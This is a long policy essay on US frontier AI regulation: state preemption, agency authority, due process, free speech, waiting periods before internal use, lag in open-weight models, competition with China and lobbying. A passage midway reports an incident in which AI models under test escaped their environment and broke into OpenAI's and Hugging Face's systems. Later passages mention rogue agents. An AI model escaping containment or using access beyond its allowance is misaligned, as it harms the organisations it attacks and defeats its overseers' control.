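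Anthropic's draft would bar state suspensions based on catastrophic risk. Cimino said the company would revise the text to clarify that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Hashim argued that the draft did not meet this condition because it displaced the state laws without ever letting the Commerce Department raise its own standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, said that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

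The FRONTIER Act could also leave states unable to enforce their own disclosure rules even if a court struck down the bill's, because Section 9 does not make preemption depend on whether the federal duties survive.

### Constitutional limits

#### Agency authority

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented application of export-control law, because it targeted the mere use of AI models. The Supreme Court has become suspicious of agencies that find large new powers in old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Blocking a product with hundreds of millions of users could well be such a decision.

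An explicit law would remove most of this doubt. The FRONTIER Act states who may block a model and on what ground, and it applies to development and sales "in interstate or foreign commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. The secretary would still be bound by the definition of catastrophic risk, so an order against a model that merely spread embarrassing rumours would be unlawful.

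#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. Courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city officials to seize and destroy spoiled food before any hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. The same exception seems likely to cover a model that could help someone shut down a power grid.

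The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern by allowing a provisional order without notice, followed soon by a hearing. Its weakest point is the delay before an ordinary court can review the order. Developers can go to court immediately only if they claim that Section 8 itself, or the secretary's position or authority, is unconstitutional. A complaint that officials applied a valid law unfairly to one model might have to wait. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem because a judge decides before the restriction begins.

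#### Free speech

The First Amendment is a particular problem for licensing because courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard or read it. Duffield of the Cato Institute called the model bill that Zvi reviewed an unconstitutional system of prior restraint.

Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that model weights deserve similar protection, or that an order blocking a chatbot also blocks the lawful text it writes for users. The government could answer that people can't read weights the way they read source code, and that it wants to prevent harm the model could do, such as damage to a power grid, regardless of the ideas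 the model expresses. Courts usually judge rules aimed at such effects less strictly than rules aimed at a message. The government's argument is fairly strong for hacking tools but weaker for a model that explains dangerous biology in words.

If courts treated a release as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would be an important precedent. The Supreme Court ruled that a state could require approval for films only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, any restraint before court review was brief, and a court decided promptly. A licensing system that put the burden of proof on Atlas would probably fail this test. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would also be vulnerable. Anthropic's draft would fit the test best because it requires the government to persuade a judge first.

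The Cato Institute analyzed the June draft and did not think it created major new problems for speech through AI, but wanted the draft to do more than order a study of free-expression issues. The study was to cover issues including jawboning, in which officials informally pressure companies to restrict speech. The FRONTIER Act dropped the study, so its main protection against such pressure is the clause that makes Section 8 the only lawful route.

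## What a release rule does not reach

A limit on releases affects only models that a covered developer wants to release. A company may use a dangerous model internally and never sell it. Another developer may publish an equally capable open-weight model, or a company abroad may build one under different rules.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer may have good reasons to keep its strongest model for internal use. Running it may cost more than customers will pay, or the company may prefer to use it to train a smaller, cheaper model for sale. A rule that applies only to releases adds another reason, since the company can avoid the rule by keeping the model to itself. But a thief can still steal the weights of an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and it can do harm that nobody intended.

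In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped the test environment, attacked OpenAI's research systems and broke into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. OpenAI confirmed this on 21 July, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. A ban on releasing that model would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was only testing it.

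An internal model can also speed up the development of its successor. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. It is also unclear how far the result applies to messier work without clear answers. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore better than the evidence for any particular figure.

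If progress doubles in speed, safety staff have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. A test before release may come too late for them, because by then the developer may have been using the model for months to help build the next one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover internal use, but only where the risk is imminent and catastrophic. They were not designed to set a steady limit on the pace of development.

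### Amodei's proposed speed limit

On 30 November Amodei proposed such a limit in an outline for federal legislation. Developers would have to assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or deploy it internally, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would also have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

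The wait is meant to control recursive self-improvement without banning every use of AI in AI research. Developers have used models for years to write code that filters training data, for example, and Amodei considers such uses unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding the process. Amodei thinks that this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

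Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. During the wait, it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but it may use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. OpenAI said it had similarly delayed its next flagship model.

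The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) saw the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. The two-firm example also predicts this gap, since a company loses little by waiting briefly but could lose its position by waiting longer. Amodei noted that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up a company's whole lead.

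Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. His conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who thinks disaster is likely. Amodei, however, believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

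#### How officials could verify a wait

A wait is useful as a common rule only if outsiders can tell when it started and whether the developer kept to it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a model's exact weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The process would work like this:

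1. The developer saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and files its hash with an auditor.
2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. Training may continue during the wait, but each later checkpoint needs its own hash and its own wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may approve early use of one named checkpoint, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

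Under annawang's plan, a family of models is covered as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, because they would add up. But the developer would make the first measurement of the improvement, and annawang proposes penalties for developers that wrongly claim a model is not covered.

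The hash shows that a checkpoint existed on the filing date, but not that the developer has no other model running on servers the auditor has never seen. To rule that out, an auditor would also have to inspect records of what the developer's computers were doing, which is easier for embedded evaluators than for occasional visitors.

The public can verify only so much, even when evaluators have good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep them out of a public report, but competitors and voters then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions. A government inspector with the right to see everything would not have to trust the company as much, but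 the public would still have to trust the inspector.

#### How much time a wait buys

A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because the developer can keep using its previous model. Suppose each new model does research twice as fast as the last, and building the next generation takes longer than the wait. In 60 days the old model does work that the new one would have done in 30, so the wait delays research by only 30 days per generation. Häggström calculated that a 14-day wait for each of six generations would add up to a delay of 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happened during the waits. If the old model kept working at half the new one's speed, the total delay would be 42 days.

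A wait has a stronger effect if AI starts to improve so quickly that several generations of models could be built within 60 days. Under a 60-day wait, only models at least 60 days old may help with research, so the cycle of one model helping to build the next can repeat at most about six times a year, however fast the models work. With a 14-day wait, it could repeat 26 times a year. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

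Forecasters have estimated the total effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the project's latest model to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

| Milestone | Delay from a wait of 60 to 90 days | Delay from a wait of 14 days |
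|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days | 37 days |

Both sets of results rest on the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm each other. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and he generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. He estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thought this estimate was somewhat too low.

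In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait he proposes would provide less time than that. Lifland still supports it as a first step, but wants a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would slow research immediately, including research done with older models, but inspectors would have to decide which computing counts as research.

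A waiting period has a similar definition problem. A model allowed to write safety software during the wait might also find a faster way to run experiments, which would help capability researchers. If the company sells the model during the wait, a customer could also use it to build AI. Regulators would need detailed rules on permitted uses, but developers would know far more than regulators about which uses mattered.

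### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither it nor the government can recall the copies. They are also hard to find, because altering a copy changes its digital fingerprint, so a website searching for exact copies will miss it. A rule on open-weight models therefore has to work before publication.

The protection from restricting a closed model depends partly on how soon a comparable open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index of general ability. It compares each open-weight model with the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown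 to 93 days.

Other measurements show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI compared models' hacking ability and reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, estimated the lag in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from the length of tasks that models can complete.

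| What was measured | Leading open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, all countries | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December |
| General ability, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days on 3 December |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Length of tasks | Not given | About 4.4 months in September |

The hacking figure is the most relevant to restrictions such as those on Mythos Preview. It roughly matches the early end of Anthropic's June forecast that other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. But Epoch AI published it before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the lag may since have shrunk. Raschka's method probably understates the lag behind the best private models, because it starts counting when a closed model goes on public sale and leaves out any time when only the developer or selected partners could use it.

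A few extra months can help defenders a lot. Suppose their software has 10,000 serious flaws and they repair a fifth of the remaining ones each month. Attackers would have about 5,100 flaws left to exploit if they got an open-weight model after three months, but about 2,300 if they got it after six and a half. The repairs also continue to protect people after the restriction ends, provided that users install them.

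Temporarily restricting access to a model helps less against biological weapons than against hacking. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in a day, but developing a vaccine or fitting buildings with better air filters takes much longer. A six-month restriction might therefore make a model that can hack fairly safe to release, while doing little about a model that can help design a virus.

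The most direct proposal is to ban the publication of very capable open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt one. A ban on American releases alone would not have changed the overall lag in early December, because the leading open-weight model was Chinese. Removing every Chinese open-weight model instead would have increased the lag from 93 days to at most 177. A ban would also have deprived American researchers and small firms of models they can inspect and run themselves.

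A narrower rule could require a developer to offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights only after outsiders had tested the model with its safeguards removed. Lawmakers could also regulate companies that rent out access to open-weight models. The largest open-weight models need many expensive chips, so most people use them through these companies, which can check users' identities and block requests. Neither measure would stop a well-funded criminal group from running a foreign model on its own machines.

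### Foreign developers and the US market

China already requires some developers to get official clearance before launching a product. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This requirement is closer to licensing than any US law.

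The Chinese rules are mainly about content. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to encourage subversion, discrimination or violence. They do not specifically require developers to test whether a model can take over a computer network or escape its developer's control, and they exempt research and internal use that involves no service to the public in mainland China. A Chinese government framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is non-binding guidance. A chatbot's approval in China is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous its weights would be once published.

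US law can apply to a foreign developer that sells access to Americans, as the three state laws already do. But a developer without American staff or property might ignore a fine. The government would then have to act against the businesses between the developer and its American customers, such as app stores, cloud companies and payment services. It did this in 2024, when the Commerce Department banned US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and Congress passed a law forbidding app stores to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025.

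Downloads are harder to control. The government could tell American websites to remove a foreign model's weights and forbid American companies to use the model in their products. This would help keep American developers from losing customers to foreign ones, because a bank that could not buy a restricted American model could not lawfully switch to an equally capable Chinese one. It would do much less to protect the bank, since criminals could download the Chinese model from a foreign website and attack from abroad.

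### The China objection

Many opponents of US limits argue that American developers would lose time or money while Chinese developers would not be bound by the same law, so China would eventually take the lead in AI. An authoritarian government would then control the same dangerous models, they argue. The objection is serious because the leader in AI may gain military and economic power that later safety rules cannot take away.

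The China objection applies much more strongly to limits on development than to limits on release. Chatham House, criticising the June restrictions, pointed out that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. Anthropic, for example, could continue its research while it kept Mythos Preview off the market. Restricted access can also make it harder for foreign rivals to train their own models on an American model's answers. The developer loses sales, and a long restriction could leave it with less money for chips, but that effect is slower and smaller than the effect of a ban on using the model for research.

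A waiting period uses up some of the US lead over China. According to Parekh, Amodei put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's forecast would use about 70% of a six-month lead or 35% of a twelve-month one. These percentages are probably too high, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would progress more slowly if those models improved more slowly. But they could be too low if China is closer than Amodei thinks.

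Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks Congress to pass three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this point. Chips are a sensible target because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and officials can count and track physical goods more easily than files. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by three months, American developers could spend about three more months on precautions without shrinking their lead.

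Chip controls are also imperfect. Chatham House's experts have argued that tighter restrictions on either models or chips "will not fully prevent their proliferation". Smugglers can get chips into China, Chinese manufacturers can improve their own, and developers can learn to train good models with less computing power. The controls may be worthwhile even if they only slow China, but a US policy that depended on them working perfectly would be fragile.

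Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that Washington was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

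They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. The United States can safely act alone if a few extra months are enough, but if the research needs years, only an agreement that includes China can provide the time. The evidence does not settle the question, but it suggests that a slowdown by the United States alone cannot safely last very long.

Governments in an international agreement would face the same incentives as the firms in the two-firm example, with no regulator above them to punish a breach. Each side would need a way to check the other's data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control, because well-resourced developers in several countries would have to agree. As a small start, the White House took steps in September to set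 up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both governments respond to an attack by runaway agents, but it would not limit what either country may build.

### Allies cut off from US models

Restrictions meant to keep a model from adversaries can also deny it to allies. After the June export controls cut off the EU, European defenders could not use Mythos to examine their own systems. Chatham House expected the EU to regain access once the controls ended.

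Americans were not fully protected from this. Companies in many countries use the same software, and American businesses depend on foreign suppliers, banks and hospitals. If an American defender finds a flaw in a shared program, everyone can install the repair. But only a Belgian hospital or its contractors are likely to search the hospital's network for flaws, and they are not allowed to use the model to do it.

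At the G7, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the strongest models. The scheme would be better for allies than sudden exclusion, especially if it included their public testing institutes, but Chatham House warned that it would increase fears of a security gap between countries inside and outside it. Some countries already prefer Chinese open-weight models, and an unreliable American supply gives others a reason to switch. Restrictions that push countries to Chinese suppliers would reduce American influence and the number of users whom American developers can monitor.

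### How much leakage a restriction can tolerate

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it stops only some misuse. Suppose releasing a hacking model to everyone would cause $100 million in damage a month, and restricting it costs the developer and honest users $40 million a month. While criminals have no alternative, the restriction prevents all $100 million of damage. Once they can do 60% of the damage with other models, it prevents only $40 million, which no longer exceeds its cost. If a new open-weight model lets them do 90% of the damage, the restriction prevents only $10 million a month and still costs $40 million.

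More severe risks justify a restriction even when the gaps are large. If a model's help with biological weapons caused an expected $1 billion of damage a month, a restriction that prevented only a tenth of that damage would still save $100 million at a cost of $40 million. The restriction would break even if it missed 96% of the damage.

Real estimates will be much less certain, but the comparison suggests that some restrictions should last longer than others. Officials could review a limit on hacking functions whenever a comparable open-weight model appeared, and lift it if defenders had patched their systems. They would have reason to keep a limit on biological functions much longer. They would need to assess a limit on internal use separately, because a foreign open-weight model does not make it any safer for an American company to lose control of its own model.

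## What developers lobby for, and the charge of regulatory capture

Several plans for restrictions on all frontier developers come from companies that would have to obey them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed a detailed federal law, and leaders of both companies have spent money on politics. Critics suspect regulatory capture. Judging that charge requires knowing what each developer asked for, what it could gain, and whether it asked for the same thing in private.

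### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's public position has become stricter. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow the parts of SB 1047 that would let the state act before any harm occurred, and in 2025 it supported laws that mainly require disclosure. Amodei explained the change in an essay on 10 June 2026. He wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain, but that Mythos Preview had shown they were now real. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

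The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would make developers report on their models' risks at least every six months and certify each year that they follow their own safety rules. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to stop a dangerous model: an agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could let the agency impose these penalties itself or require it to sue.

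Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the testing proposal and for a companion plan on job losses. In July Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, matching its February donation. Anthropic said the framework was the core of what it wanted lawmakers to adopt.

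Anthropic's lobbyists turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The draft would have let a judge block a model only in narrow circumstances and would have overridden several state safety laws.

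Much of the anger came from safety advocates, who might have been Anthropic's allies. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim objected to the timing as well as the content. Work on the FRONTIER Act had started in June, before a summer of incidents with runaway AI agents made safety a much bigger political issue. Anthropic circulated a weaker text after those incidents, when Congress might have accepted a stronger one.

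Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the section on state laws. He said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz was not satisfied. A company's draft can become the starting point for negotiations, so a weak draft may lead to an even weaker law.

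In early December Amodei said he had not read the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said his team had exceeded its task by writing a complete document, and that the draft's language on state laws was too broad. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed, and planned to join the lobbying in person.

By then he had published a new outline. In his November essay Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

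1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models and developers must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The industry must pace the frontier, which means increasing models' capabilities more slowly.

He also took a clearer position on the states. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he said federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He thought states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

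### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI once asked for more government control than it does now. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw licences. In June 2026 he went to Washington to argue against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

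OpenAI set out its alternative on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It proposed yearly audits, protection for whistleblowers, security for unreleased model weights, and mandatory CAISI tests that could not block a release. The paper strongly emphasizes preemption, through what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". States first pass similar laws, as California, New York and Illinois have done. Congress then turns the common parts into a federal law, adds to them, and displaces state laws on the same frontier risks.

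OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. But a framework can be enacted long before anyone can carry it out. Khan warned that Congress could preempt the state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. Until then, companies would face fewer working rules than before. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal tests are ready.

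OpenAI's position changed during the summer. On 15 July its chief global affairs officer was still promoting reverse federalism in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Two weeks later Altman said on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the change to two OpenAI agents that had gone rogue. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. OpenAI wanted developers to notify any organisation if their models had broken through its security and reached its protected systems or confidential data.

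By 9 September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also asked governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop". He endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them. This was a change from June, though he did not propose giving any particular official the power to stop a release.

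### The other large developers

The agreements that Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have signed or refused are the best guide to what they would accept. The European Code of Practice is especially useful because its safety chapter limits releases. Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

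| Developer | Testing and disclosure | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asks for mandatory tests, risk reports and outside evaluators | Asks for a government power to block models |
| OpenAI | Asks for mandatory government tests and outside audits | Opposed required approval in June; has since asked for shared rules on slowing or stopping |
| Google | Accepted voluntary US tests and reviews | Signed the EU Code |
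| Microsoft | Accepted voluntary US tests | Signed the EU Code; proposed licences in 2023 |
| xAI | Accepted voluntary US tests | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
| Meta | Accepted voluntary US reviews | Refused the EU Code |

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has personally gone further in supporting regulation than the company has in writing. He backed SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But that response doesn't commit him to anything, and the EU Code lets each developer that signs it judge its own risks.

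Many employees of AI developers want more than their employers have promised. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a rule on releases. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic regulation, since an international agreement may take longer.

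### Money for lobbying and elections

Companies pay lobbyists to persuade officials, and they or their owners can also pay to help elect officials who already agree with them. According to lobbying reports filed with Congress, Anthropic spent $720,000 on lobbying in 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million, and Meta spent more than $24 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and predate the current bills.

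Election spending now far exceeds those early lobbying budgets, and two rival networks dominate it. Both use super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from a page published by Rep. Lieu's office and from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
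|---|---|---|
| Policy | Rapid AI development under a national framework | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway, Perplexity | Anthropic; the group does not publish a list |
| Money raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Money spent | Over $24 million on primaries by the end of June | $20 million by about the same time |
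| Cash left | $31 million on 30 June | About $1.8 million in its three super PACs |

The groups' own totals are less reliable than official filings. Leading the Future's filings show it had collected $75 million, $50 million less than it announced. The difference might be unpaid pledges or money held by affiliated organisations. Public First Action may also hold money outside its super PACs.

The networks opposed each other early on in a Manhattan congressional race, where one candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

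Anthropic required Public First Action to use the company's $40 million only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This limits Anthropic's direct role in elections, but paying for a group's educational work can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, which exists to spend money on elections.

OpenAI's connection to the other network is also indirect. Brockman, a co-founder and leader of the company, gave to Leading the Future and so helped pay for attacks on the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI says it supported. A personal gift is not company policy, but lawmakers could reasonably wonder whether the gift or the stated support better showed what OpenAI wanted.

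### The theory of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can subsidize them, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products and help keep prices high.

The industry tends to win because each company has a lot at stake, while the public's loss is divided among many people. Suppose a rule brings five AI developers an extra $1 billion a year in total, paid by 100 million customers. Each developer gains an average of $200 million, so it can afford a large lobbying campaign, while each customer loses an average of $10, which is hardly worth writing to Congress about.

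Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that US states set in the 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, and farmers wanted high limits because they used trucks to carry their crops. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks and where railways faced less of a threat from road transport. Officials said the limits protected roads, but the limits also partly followed these groups' interests.

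All four of Stigler's benefits could appear in AI regulation. Public money could pay for tests that make developers' products more trusted. Compliance costs could discourage new competitors, and a ban on open weights would remove a cheap substitute. A legally required limit on releases could also let the largest companies jointly hold back products without breaking antitrust law. None of this proves that the companies want rules for these reasons, because a rule that protects the public may have the same side effects.

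### Who makes the charge

David Sacks has made the accusation most prominently. In October 2025, while he was Trump's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. In 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded Google Brain, similarly said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

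OpenAI's September requests drew the same criticism. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that a large developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply.

Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, makes the charge from the opposite political direction. He thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned about AI but puts his commercial ambitions first, and that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. Unlike Sacks, who wants lighter regulation, Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules. He worries that companies will end up supervising themselves, and compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He argues that an evaluator who sits next to an Anthropic employee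 and earns a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at the company.

The critics' interests matter too. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, so both could lose money if regulation burdened new companies. Their arguments may still be correct, as may Anthropic's.

Sacks and Karpf also describe two kinds of capture, which should produce different rules. Rules meant to keep rivals out would be expensive for small companies and cheap for large ones. Rules meant to avoid real supervision would be weak even for the largest companies and would displace stronger rules. A proposal could serve both aims, and evidence against one doesn't rule out the other.

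### What a developer gains by restricting access

Restricting access reduces a developer's sales, but it can also protect its lead, for example by preventing distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange had cost 5 cents, they would have cost about $800,000 in total, far less than training a frontier model from scratch.

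A model available only to vetted partners is much harder to copy in this way. Anthropic's June framework would also create channels for large developers to report distillation attacks to the government and each other. Preventing copying can improve safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it benefits the original developer even when the copy would be harmless, so lawmakers should treat distillation partly as a dispute between competitors.

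Control over access also gives a developer power over customers that compete with it. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The reduction was an ordinary commercial decision that no safety rule required. This power over customers became a bigger concern in 2026, when companies in many fields depended on a few frontier models.

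The limits on Fable 5 show how hard it can be to separate safety motives from competitive ones. Weakening the model's help with AI research could slow dangerous work, but it also hindered Anthropic's rivals. One would expect a limit meant for safety to be public and to apply to Anthropic's own researchers too, but this one was secret at first. The company's later 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is closer to an equal restriction, though it is much shorter than the limit on customers.

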